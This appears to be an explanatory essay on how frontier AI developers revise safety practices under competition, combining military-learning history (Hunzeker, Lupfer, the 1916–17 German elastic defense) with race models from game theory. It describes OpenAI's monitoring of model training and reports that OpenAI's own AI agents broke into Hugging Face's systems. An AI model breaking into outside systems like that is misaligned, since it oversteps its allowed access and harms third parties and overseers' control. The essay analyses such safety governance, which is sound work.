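# How safety practices in AI developers change under intense competitive pressure

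## AI developers, safety practices and the study of wartime learning

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In late 2026 they compete for customers, capital for chips and data centers, a small pool of skilled researchers, and the lead in research. They also write rules to keep their models from doing harm, and they revise those rules as they compete. Can an organization improve its safety rules while competing with its rivals, and if so, what characteristics does it need?

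OpenAI has changed its safety rules in both directions. In April 2025 the company gave itself permission to loosen its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones ("we may adjust our requirements", as quoted in Fortune (2025)). In August 2026 it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and tightened the rules for its research, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it admits to "great cost and delays". The first change was only a permission, so it carries less weight than the second. But OpenAI was racing competitors on both dates, so competition alone can't explain which way the rules moved.

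### One model, from training to release

Safety practices are the things a developer routinely does to prevent harm from its models, such as testing them, deciding on their release, monitoring them and responding when something goes wrong. A safety framework is a set of published rules that link levels of model capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework, which it presented as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The two overlap, but according to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. These voluntary practices are the ones a company can most easily change on its own.

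OpenAI's model Astra was in training in the summer of 2026. Models like Astra write and run code during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI requires that this code run in a sealed-off environment, with controls between it and the internet. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

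Developers test models during training. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The next step is the release gate, where a developer can hold back a model that fails a safety requirement. The technology site TechSpot reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release because of its cyber capabilities. Monitoring and security limits continue after release and vary with the model and the risk.

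Much of this was new that August. OpenAI had earlier focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving some training and tool use unmonitored. After its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. It did so before revising its original safety framework, which dates largely from December 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company now considered that framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. In its own post, OpenAI was milder and promised an approach that builds on the framework.

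### Doctrine, and why armies are worth studying

Armies are familiar with this gap between written rules and daily habits. Their written rules are called doctrine, which is guidance on how to fight, approved by an armed force's highest authority. In *Dying to Learn* (2021), the political scientist and former Marine Michael Hunzeker adds that the organization spreads doctrine widely and usually writes it down, often in vague language because nobody can foresee the next battlefield well enough to be specific. The US Army had 344 doctrinal manuals in early 2020.

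Military doctrine lets units coordinate when they can't reach one another. Junior leaders learn from it how to decide without orders, and it preserves experience that an army would otherwise lose through casualties. It also influences what the army buys and whom it recruits. Hunzeker suspects that the arguments officers have while drafting doctrine matter more than the finished text. A safety framework plausibly serves several of these purposes for an AI developer, though Hunzeker does not draw this analogy.

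*The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Barry Posen, 1984), a founding work of the field, uses "doctrine" more broadly, to mean the part of a state's security strategy that determines which military means to use and how. Posen treats the weapons a force owns as evidence of its doctrine. By the same reasoning, the computing power a developer uses for monitoring would be better evidence of its safety practice than anything in its safety framework.

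Armies are worth studying because war forces them to change written rules and ingrained habits quickly, across hundreds of thousands of people, with poor information, while an enemy does the same. Preparation helps less than one might hope. Before 1914, British, French and German officers studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, saw that firepower was changing the battlefield, and argued hard about what to do. All three armies still got it wrong. Hunzeker told Filipoff, in an interview also titled *Dying to Learn*, that none of them had a deliberate plan for learning once the fighting started. Officers can notice that the best way to fight is about to change without knowing in which direction or how far. Hunzeker points out that tanks had little effect on the best way to fight in the First World War, while the simpler breech-loading rifle had a large effect in its day.

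More recent wars suggest that armies can get better at learning. *Adaptation War* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, finds that over three years of fighting both Ukraine and Russia have become faster at learning and at passing lessons on to their forces and industries. Because both sides improved, neither could count on keeping the advantage.

Hunzeker's theory assumes that at any point in a war some ways of fighting are better than others, even if the best becomes clear only in hindsight, and that armies want to win while losing as few lives and as little matériel as possible. The first assumption carries over to AI safety fairly well, but the second does not, because an army with a bad doctrine loses its own soldiers, while a developer with a weak safety practice may save time and money, and much of the resulting harm may fall on other people. War therefore pushes armies toward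 better doctrine, however slowly and bloodily, but it is hard to find anything in the race between developers that pushes as reliably toward better safety rules.

### Who makes an army change

Much of the literature starts from the expectation that armed forces will stay as they are. *An Army Transformed* (Nielsen, 2010) summarizes the reasons. Large organizations rely on standard procedures to coordinate many people, and any change disrupts those procedures. Officers absorb a shared idea of what their service is for. Senior leaders owe their rank to the existing way of doing things and, like the leaders of other large organizations, dislike uncertainty. These tendencies are not inevitable. Nielsen cites the historian Williamson Murray on the German army between the world wars, where a habit of critical examination and trust between levels of command made it easier to admit failures openly.

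Posen argues that if armies tend to stagnate, someone outside may have to push them to change. He tested two theories against three cases from the years between the world wars: the German Blitzkrieg, the British air defense system, and the French defensive doctrine associated with the Maginot Line. Organization theory predicts that armies will protect their own interests and routines, while balance of power theory predicts that states will respond to the strength of their rivals. Balance of power theory explained more. A threatening rival alarms political leaders, who then intervene in their own armed forces with the help of "mavericks", officers whose unconventional ideas the hierarchy has not adopted.

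The AI counterparts of Posen's civilians are regulators and company boards. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down. TechSpot noted that little more than a week before the slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned that the Senate would act if AI companies did not slow down, but only the timing suggests that his warning influenced OpenAI.

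Stephen Rosen disagreed with Posen about where the push for military innovation comes from. According to one reviewer, Rosen found that innovation is not "much influenced by civilian leaders or thinkers". In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argues that respected senior officers see that the security environment has changed and form a "theory of victory", a picture of the coming war and how to win it. They turn that theory into concrete new tasks, then open promotion paths for officers who practice the new way of war, so that reformers rise instead of leaving. At an AI company, the counterpart is an executive who makes safety work a route to seniority. Nielsen's study of the US Army's recovery after Vietnam also gives the main role to leaders inside the organization. On this reading, external events usually don't determine how the organization responds.

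Rosen's mechanism is too slow for anyone in a race because careers take decades, and Rosen thought major innovation belonged mainly to peacetime. The Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko challenged that view of peacetime in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026). Ukrainian units first used commercial drones as a stopgap against a larger enemy. In February 2024, two years into the full-scale invasion, Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military, a change on the scale Rosen expected mainly in peacetime. Small units and volunteers did much of the inventing, and senior leaders combined the results and made them standard. Zhuiko calls Rosen's model incomplete rather than wrong, because it describes armies whose research was slow and centralized. This is a single case, described by an officer in the army involved, and Ukraine was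 fighting for its survival. It is still fair evidence that large reforms can happen during a war.

In Zhuiko's story, change also comes from below, which Posen and Rosen leave little room for. Adam Grissom made this complaint about the whole field in 2006. According to van der Vorm's *The crucible of war* (2023), Grissom sorted the research into four schools, which focused on relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between the services, rivalry between branches of one service, and culture. In all four, change came from the top. Grissom pointed out that in many cases units in the field had started it, sometimes against the wishes of their own organization, and that nobody had a real theory of how that worked.

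Theo Farrell's *Improving in War* (2010) follows British brigades in Helmand, Afghanistan, from 2006 to 2009 through their plans, their reports and interviews. *Detecting the Need for Change*, by Hunzeker and Harkness, lists the preconditions that Farrell thought made successful adaptation most likely: the prospect of defeat, decentralization, and turnover among leaders. Later in the article, they add supportive leadership. In an AI company, the counterparts of Farrell's brigades are the researchers and engineers who run the models every day and see them misbehave first.

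The preconditions for wartime learning apply unevenly to AI developers. Companies also have decentralization and turnover, but "defeat" for a developer most naturally means falling behind a rival, and that prospect could as easily lead it to drop a safeguard as to improve one. A serious incident is a better parallel to defeat, but it may come too late.

Front-line change has critics even within military studies. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) reviews the work of Sergio Catignani, who argued that when units improvise very well, the institution can face less pressure to learn because the problem seems under control. Improvised fixes also get lost. Hunzeker and Harkness retell Nina Kollars's comparison of gun trucks, the armed vehicles that American soldiers built to protect convoys. In Vietnam the builders were scattered, and the army lost most of their solutions or other units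 reinvented them. In Iraq the army happened to group the technicians in two places, and good designs spread.

Because some unit is always trying something new, Hunzeker and Harkness judge wartime learning by whether the highest command responsible for winning the war changed what it did. By that standard, a safety team that invents a better test has not changed its AI company's safety practice until the people who approve its releases use the test. Hunzeker and Harkness also hold that Farrell's preconditions do not determine whether an army adapts unless it also has standing feedback loops through which it can learn that it is failing.

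### Hunzeker's theory: assessment, command and training

Hunzeker's own explanation is based on how an army is organized. Hunzeker told Filipoff that American officers tend to see decentralization as good because it leaves room for initiative and debate. Scholars see a tradeoff. Decentralization produces ideas but also lets subordinates resist changes they dislike, while centralization spreads changes quickly but stifles the debate that would show whether they work. Hunzeker noticed that an army can centralize some tasks and decentralize others.

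Assessment, command and training theory (ACT) says which. It predicts that an army will learn faster than one organized in any other way if it meets these conditions:

1. On the battlefield, it delegates moderate amounts of authority over command and control.
2. It keeps tight central control over training.
3. It has a unit of rigorously trained analysts who have access to the highest levels of command and the power to do independent analysis, including the power to take unfavorable positions.

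"Moderate" is imprecise, but the tradeoff suggests that units need enough freedom to experiment, though not so much that each commander can ignore the result. The analysts then sort good ideas from bad, which high commands on the Western Front mostly neglected to do because daily operations took up their time.

Hunzeker's theory is most concrete about training. Hunzeker measures central control by oversight, enforcement and geography, and argues that ideally an army would train everyone at one time in one place. When many schools teach the same method, the method degrades with each copy, and instructors who dislike it can go on teaching the old one. The German army centralized training more than its opponents did before the war and tightened control further as the war went on. The British did not fully centralize theirs until the middle of 1918, and the French never really did, especially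 for infantry. In Hunzeker's account, the new tactics spread fastest in the German army, then the British, then the French.

Hunzeker deliberately emphasizes structure over leaders. Erich Ludendorff often gets the credit for German storm troop tactics, but much of the thinking behind them took place under his predecessor, Erich von Falkenhayn. Nobody has a convincing way to predict which leaders will back the right change, but some organizations seem to learn better than others under successive leaders. Leaders still matter in this account, since the German army would not have adopted the tactics wholesale without Ludendorff's support.

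The AI counterpart is company structure: how much discretion research teams have, who teaches and enforces safety procedures, and whether analysts with unwelcome findings can reach the chief executive or the board. A company can change its structure more easily than it can ensure it has a visionary leader, so Hunzeker's theory, if true, is the most practical of the four.

### How much weight the military studies can bear

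The evidence for all this is thin, partly because Posen and Hunzeker draw on the same three countries, France, Britain and Germany. Hunzeker had good reason to choose the Western Front. A review, TDHJ's *Dying to Learn*, repeats the description of it as the closest thing war offers to a "natural laboratory", with three similar armies facing the same conditions, and mentions shorter "shadow cases" from the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq. But three armies are very few for testing a theory with three variables. If the army that learned fastest also had the best arrangement on all three, the comparison can't show which arrangement made it learn faster.

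Scholars also tend to pick cases whose outcome they already know. Hunzeker tried to explain why the German army "seemed to have learned faster" and still lost the war. Nielsen chose the US Army's recovery because it was a striking success, and everyone who reads about the Maginot Line knows of France's defeat in 1940. When the result is known, it is easy to find some feature of the organization that fits it. Hunzeker and Harkness warn that research on wartime adaptation leaves "ample room for cherry picking cases", since some scholars study battalions and others study divisions or whole armies. Most of that research also concerns counterinsurgency, where the fighting is decentralized, so the apparent benefit of decentralization could come from the kind of war. They write that the opposite may hold in conventional combat.

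Van der Vorm finds no common theory of how military organizations change, and cautions that organizations can learn the wrong lessons. Griffin worries that much of the recent work relied on Western militaries being unusually open to outside scholars, and that this openness may not last. Researchers studying AI developers already have this problem, because much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's changes of August 2026 comes from OpenAI.

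So the four explanations are better treated as hypotheses than as established results. Hunzeker's makes the most definite predictions, but much of its support comes from one army, Germany's, which rewrote its defensive doctrine in the winter of 1916–17, halfway through a war it was in danger of losing.

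## How the German Army changed its defensive doctrine in 1916–17

For the first two years of trench warfare, the German army on the Western Front followed the rule *halten, was zu halten ist* ("hold on to whatever can be held"). In practice, troops had to hold the foremost trench and retake it if the enemy captured it. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (1981), by US Army captain Timothy Lupfer, explains why commanders kept to this rule. Their soldiers had suffered heavy casualties for the ground, governments made propaganda out of every enemy retreat, and losing a trench was bad for morale. Officers also worried that permission to fall back would weaken discipline.

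The German high command (OHL) had already softened the rule a little. From October 1915 its instructions called for at least two defensive positions, far enough apart that the enemy would have to attack each separately. But when the British and French attacked on the Somme in July 1916, the generals in charge still insisted on holding the front line. The British alone fired more than 1.6 million shells in the opening bombardment and assault. German infantry were packed into the forward trenches, well within range of the Allied guns, and their commanders sent in more men as the battle went on. OHL relieved some commanders who had failed to retake a lost trench, which gave officers a good personal reason to attack even when they thought a trench wasn't worth the casualties.

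The rule kept the Allies from breaking through, so it was easy to justify. But *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* (Cowan 2019) reports that some senior officers complained that the casualties were out of all proportion to the ground at stake. Divisions lasted about two weeks on average before they needed relief, and the army suffered about 1.2 million casualties in 1916. Germany had fewer men and shells than the Allies and could not keep trading losses with them. A revision is a change made to a rule because evidence showed that it served its purpose badly, and by the autumn OHL had plenty of such evidence.

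### The elastic defense

On December 1, 1916, the German supreme command (OHL) issued *Principles of Command in the Defensive Battle in Position Warfare*. The defenders' basic aim was now to preserve their own strength while making the attackers exhaust themselves, rather than to hold ground. Historians call this elastic defense in depth, because the defenders give ground and then counterattack to retake it.

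In the ideal case, the few men in the outpost zone (the first 500 to 1,000 meters) left their trenches for shell holes when the Allied bombardment began, moving sideways, back or forward to escape the fire. The attackers crossed this zone and reached the main line of resistance. Where the terrain allowed, this line was on a slope facing away from the enemy, so that Allied artillery observers couldn't see it. Behind it lay a battle zone one and a half to three kilometers deep, dotted with hidden machine-gun posts. By this point the attackers were outrunning their artillery support, which followed a fixed timetable and couldn't adjust to what they met. German guns fired behind them to cut off reinforcements, and German infantry counterattacked at once, before the attackers could dig in. The smallest nearby units struck first, with battalions and whole divisions waiting further back in case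 they failed.

All this depended on speed, so the commander of the forward battalion took control of any reinforcements entering the sector, even if their officer outranked him, and the doctrine forbade waiting for permission from higher headquarters to counterattack. This is a fair example of the moderate battlefield delegation that Hunzeker's theory requires, since local commanders chose when to counterattack while OHL decided how the army as a whole would fight.

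Cowan compared the first edition of the December regulation, which earlier historians had not used, with later material and concluded that it mostly codified what units were already doing. On the Somme, though, practice had varied between armies and divisions, and the German Army had no agreed principles for fighting such a battle.

### Lupfer's nine steps

Lupfer divides the German change into nine steps and warns that they did not follow a rigid sequence:

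1. Perceiving the need for change. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over OHL at the end of August 1916. Ludendorff, the dominant partner, toured the front and asked units' chiefs of staff for accurate information, "not a favorable report made to order". Ludendorff had won great victories in the east with the old tactics, but did not try to repeat them in the west.
2. Asking for ideas, especially from the units doing the fighting. Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff of the northern army group, sent staff officers to watch battles and had them answer questionnaires when they returned. Kuhl also questioned front-line officers at headquarters. They were reluctant at first, but in time would "express the burdens of their hearts". OHL studied captured documents too, including a French one from 1915 that described thinly held outposts, scattered strongpoints and sheltered reserves.
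3. Defining the change. About a dozen officers made up OHL's operations section for the Western Front. The reports they received often contradicted one another, and settling the text took until December. Lupfer credits two staff officers, Max Bauer and Captain Hermann Geyer. Cowan adds General Maximilian von Höhn, who wrote the underlying draft and had just commanded a division at Verdun and on the Somme. Höhn had lost an earlier post in 1915 after recommending a withdrawal.
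4. Spreading it. OHL published or updated companion manuals on field fortifications, aircraft, communications and trench mortars.
5. Enforcing it. Ludendorff argued for the new tactics on a staff where, by Ludendorff's own account, the controversy "raged furiously". Two generals lost their commands after failing to apply them.
6. Changing organization and equipment to fit. The army cut its infantry divisions from four regiments to three, put most artillery under division commanders and gave each infantry company light machine guns. In March 1917 it also withdrew to new positions that it had built on better defensive ground.
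7. Training. Schools for senior commanders and staff officers opened at Solesmes in February 1917 and at Sedan in March. Courses lasted a week and combined lectures with demonstrations, and the teachers asked students to criticize the tactics.
8. Evaluating the result. After the British attacked at Arras on April 9, 1917, Ludendorff telephoned officers who had been in the fighting, and OHL sent out its first lessons by April 12.
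9. Refining the doctrine. OHL issued new editions in March and September 1917 and a special manual in June. That October the Germans tried putting more men in the forward lines, lost more of them, and went back to a thin front.

Lupfer is most impressed by the speed of the change. The process began with a meeting at Cambrai on September 8, 1916, and he judges that the army was organized, trained and equipped for the new defense by April 9, 1917, seven months later. Cowan's archival evidence suggests the change was less complete. Perhaps 500 to 600 officers had taken the courses by mid-April, and the first group had finished only seven weeks before the bombardment at Arras. The 17th Reserve Division was still issuing orders based on the old tactics on March 28, whereas the 3rd Bavarian Infantry Division had practiced automatic counterattacks for months.

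### The test at Arras

April 9 went badly for the Germans. Ludendorff feared that seven months' work had been for nothing, but concluded that the principles were sound and that the German Sixth Army had misapplied them, above all by keeping its reserves too far back. This verdict suited those who had written the doctrine. Cowan cites the historian Jonathan Boff, who argues that the German inquiry was not objective and looked for individuals to blame instead of questioning the tactics. Being outnumbered also hurt the Germans. At Vimy Ridge, according to Herwig in *The Battle-Fortune of Marshal Hindenburg is not Bound up with the Possession*, 170,000 attackers faced some 40,000 Germans.

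Still, Ludendorff was probably right about much of it. Stachelbeck (2017), in *"Lessons learned" in WWI*, also blames leadership errors and flawed implementation. And the same army did far better within days, after a new chief of staff moved the reserves closer and reorganized the artillery. When the British attacked again on April 14, two of their battalions gained nothing and lost everyone outside their headquarters. The 3rd Bavarian Division, which entered the battle on April 11, suffered little more than a third of its Somme casualties. Its commander had just been running one of the new courses, but at first ordered a traditional continuous trench. Subordinates objected that aircraft would spot it, and the division fought from shell holes instead.

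The main French attack came on April 16 and failed. One German army credited the regulation with an outstanding contribution to the victory, but the Germans had captured the French plan beforehand, so the doctrine alone does not explain the victory.

The elastic defense did not solve the problem for good. In September 1917 the British turned to attacks with shallow objectives, backed by enormous resources. According to Defence-in-Depth's *When Learning Goes Bad* (2017), a post on a military studies blog, the Germans seemingly had no answer to these. Their forward garrisons were too weak to beat off the first assault, and the attacks stopped too soon to trigger the large counterattacks. The failed experiment of that October was an attempt to fix this. The post advises modern commanders, among other things, not to assume that a solution exists.

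### Lossberg's objection and the two generals at Verdun

Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, the new chief of staff at Arras, had been one of the doctrine's main opponents. He had helped run the defense on the Somme, where in July 1916 he ordered units to hold to the last man. He thought the *Principles* gave forward troops too much freedom to move back, and feared that so many small units moving around would cause chaos. He and his army commander, Fritz von Below, had more recent experience of a major defensive battle than almost anyone, and in their report on the Somme they repeated that defenders must resist to the death if necessary.

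Ludendorff had this report published as part of an official training directive. He then sent Lossberg, who had criticized the doctrine, to apply it at Arras. Lossberg did so, giving up ground where the terrain was poor. Lupfer calls him the doctrine's "supreme practitioner".

In December 1916, about two weeks after the *Principles* came out, the French attacked near Verdun. The new rules required commanders to move their reserves up behind the battle zone, but Generals von Lochow and von Zwehl had not done so. The counterattacks came too late, the French kept their gains, and both generals lost their commands.

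Lupfer's explanation is that Ludendorff tolerated disagreement that came from reflection and experience, but not careless neglect. Lossberg wrote down his reasons, addressed them to people who could change the rule, and then carried out the policy they decided on. As Lupfer tells it, Lochow and Zwehl made no argument. They left the old practice in place, and their superiors found out during a battle. This difference seems to have mattered more than whether an officer agreed with the doctrine, since Lossberg disagreed with it openly and his career still advanced.

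The evidence on Lochow and Zwehl is thinner. Two weeks is little time to change how an army positions its reserves. Crown Prince Wilhelm, who commanded the army group, blamed the defeat on the troops' poor morale, and Ludendorff's memoirs don't mention the dismissals.

Publishing Lossberg's objection also did some damage. Cowan points out that the report directly contradicted the *Principles* on withdrawal, and that new infantry regulations in February 1917 also required squads to hold out to the last man. Units preparing for the spring battles therefore had conflicting official instructions on whether to withdraw. Geyer later wrote that First Army's insistence on rigid defense had seriously impeded the German conduct of the war. Some historians see the publication as a sign of intellectual flexibility, but Cowan thinks it probably caused confusion. In its March edition, OHL also moved most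 decisions to permanently abandon a position from divisions up to corps or armies, which Cowan reads as an attempt to placate the critics.

So Ludendorff treated the dissenter well but handled his objection clumsily. By analogy, an AI developer that circulates a researcher's objection to a new safety rule should also tell its staff which rule to follow in the meantime, though none of these historians draws that inference.

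### What the change cost

All this reporting and publishing produced what Lupfer calls a paperwork nightmare, and Kuhl recalled that every attempt to reduce it failed. Units complained to OHL that they were swamped with material. In 1917 OHL restricted direct circulation to reports on urgent or local matters and took on summarizing the rest.

Ludendorff telephoned constantly to find out what was happening, and even Kuhl, an admirer, admitted that this sometimes led to interference. General Otto von Moser, who led the first of the new courses, complained that the general staff misused the telephone behind commanders' backs.

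The army was exhausted, and training took time from digging and rest. The elastic defense also required more of junior leaders just when the army had lost many of its best. Many officers doubted that hastily trained soldiers who were allowed to move back would return to fight. Lossberg's worry was therefore reasonable, even if the fighting at Arras was evidence against it.

### Did the Germans learn faster than the British?

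Both armies took terrible losses on the Somme, but Lupfer thinks the Germans learned more from it, because the British high command did not look for better tactics with enough determination. In the winter of 1917–18 the British copied the German defense from captured documents without fully understanding the role of counterattacks, and they suffered for it when the Germans attacked in March 1918. Hunzeker, who also thinks the Germans learned best, told Filipoff that the resistance of Douglas Haig, the British commander, made it harder for experiments at lower levels of the army to spread.

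In *Organizational Culture and Learning during the First World War* (Defence-in-Depth, 2015), the historian Robert Foley argues that the German and British armies learned in different ways. The Germans used schools, standardized reports and courses for instructors to spread new tactics quickly through the whole army. The British relied on personal contacts, so a good idea often stayed within one general's command until late in the war. But British officers also had friends and colleagues outside the army, who brought in civilian expertise and backed radical proposals. Foley thinks this is why the British invented the tank and the Germans, facing the same battlefield, did not.

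*'Putting Knowledge in Power'* (Fox-Godden, 2015) widens the comparison by examining how the British Army shared knowledge across six theaters of war. More than a third of the army's combat formations served outside the Western Front, according to Defence-in-Depth's *Beyond the Western Front* (2015), so a study confined to France misses much of what the army learned. Ferguson's review of *Learning to Fight*, a later book by Fox-Godden, now publishing as Aimée Fox, mentions pamphlets, secondments and mentoring among the ways knowledge spread.

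These historians disagree less than it seems. In a reply to a reader of Defence-in-Depth's *Lions Led by Donkeys* (2014), Foley conceded that British training organization "lagged pretty far behind" the German throughout the war, even though the British reformed theirs in 1917. The Germans were probably better at changing the tactics of a whole army quickly, which is what Lupfer and Hunzeker care about, and the British were probably better at finding solutions that nobody in the army had been trained to look for.

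Foley disagrees more sharply with Lupfer about who developed the new German doctrine. In January 1916, OHL had forbidden units to exchange after-action reports without its approval. This control collapsed on the Somme, where some 96 German divisions fought, many of them more than once. Tired divisions passed their reports to neighboring divisions in quiet sectors that expected to go next. Foley concludes in *Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (Defence-in-Depth, 2015) that the fighting units made the new doctrine among themselves and that OHL approved it afterward. Lupfer gives OHL and Ludendorff a much larger role.

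Cowan's position between the two is the most convincing. Reports passed quickly between units, but they often conflicted. In September 1916, for example, two neighboring armies on the Somme controlled their heavy artillery differently, which was dangerous because divisions kept moving between them. The units developed most of the new tactics, but the high command had to choose among them and train everyone in the ones it chose. Someone at a frontier AI developer would also have to choose when two teams' safety practices conflict.

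## What competitive pressure does to safety decisions

Competitive pressure is what a developer expects to lose, such as customers, investors or researchers, by being slower than its rivals. Because it depends on what the developer expects, a developer can feel pressure from a rival that is actually far behind.

Developers also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. Ordinary commercial ambition would make even a monopolist want its revenue this year rather than next. A team with a fixed launch date can run out of time for testing even if nobody else is building anything similar. Fear of the technology usually slows developers down, as it did when OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026, but it can also make a developer race to stay ahead of a company it trusts less. The remedies differ too. Postponing the launch gives a rushed team more time to test, but a developer under competitive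 pressure expects its rivals to use the delay to overtake it.

### Two labs and a prize

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it if they act alike. If only one lab cuts its safety testing, it will finish sooner and win with probability 3/4. Each lab that cuts testing also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each lab loses an amount D = 150, whichever of them caused it.

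If both labs are careful, each can expect 50. If only one cuts, it expects 75 from the prize minus 15 for the disaster (a 10 percent chance of losing 150), or 60. Its careful rival expects 25 minus the same 15, or 10. If both cut, they are again equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so each expects 50 minus 30, or 20.

| What the lab can expect | Rival is careful | Rival cuts testing |
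|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Lab cuts testing | 60 | 20 |

A lab gains 10 by cutting safety work, whatever its rival does. So both labs cut and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the risk. The competitive pressure here is 25, the expected prize money that a lab loses by being slower.

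A lab gains from cutting if a tenth of D is less than 25, which means D is below 250. Above that, a lab does better by staying careful even if its rival cuts. But D includes only the lab's own losses, so a disaster that caused the public losses of 10,000 would not change the table unless somebody made the labs bear those losses.

Liability for harm to others would raise D, and so would having a valuable reputation to lose. Other changes reduce the gain from speed. If cutting safety work raised a lab's chance of winning to only 60 percent, the lab would gain 10 and lose 15 by cutting, so both labs would stay careful. The gain is also smaller if the market has room for a runner-up. When the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, cutting brings in only 12.5.

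Labs act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. A lab that thinks cutting adds 5 points of risk instead of 10 will keep cutting until D reaches 500, so the most optimistic lab is likely to cut first. An incident can change these estimates quickly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

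Some writers think the dilemma is even worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe hitting winner and loser alike cancels out of their calculations, so they race however large it is. In the two-lab example it doesn't cancel, because a lab that cuts safety work makes the disaster more likely. It would cancel if the lab made the strong assumption that the danger was the same whatever it did, for example because its rival was certain to take the same risks.

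*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can), which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The two-lab example can't show this effect because each lab chooses once and can't react to the other.

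### Models with more labs, more time and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) vary the number of teams and what the teams know about one another. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is close to what this section calls competitive pressure, but it also covers developers that race because they distrust the others.

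In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and skimping on precautions for less.

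Surprisingly, openness between developers about their capabilities looks like a bad idea in this model. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose total safety if neither knows anything about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1 in 3, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 5 in 12, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

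Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. The threshold could represent, for example, the state of safety research or institutional preparedness. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

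The models give different results because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Developers release new AI models every few months and follow one another closely, so the repeated version is more realistic. Openness probably helps, provided labs can react to what they see.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the risk of disaster is low, the only stable outcome is a permanent race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms hold back. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Patient firms and faster safety research make restraint easier, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

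In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above some critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

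A government that limits computing power could make this race more dangerous if only a few firms are competing, because giving each of them more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe. When many firms compete, giving each one more resources raises the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues agree that more teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, so extra teams reduce the danger by making a weak team less likely to win.

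Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. Gan models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. In the model, a shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

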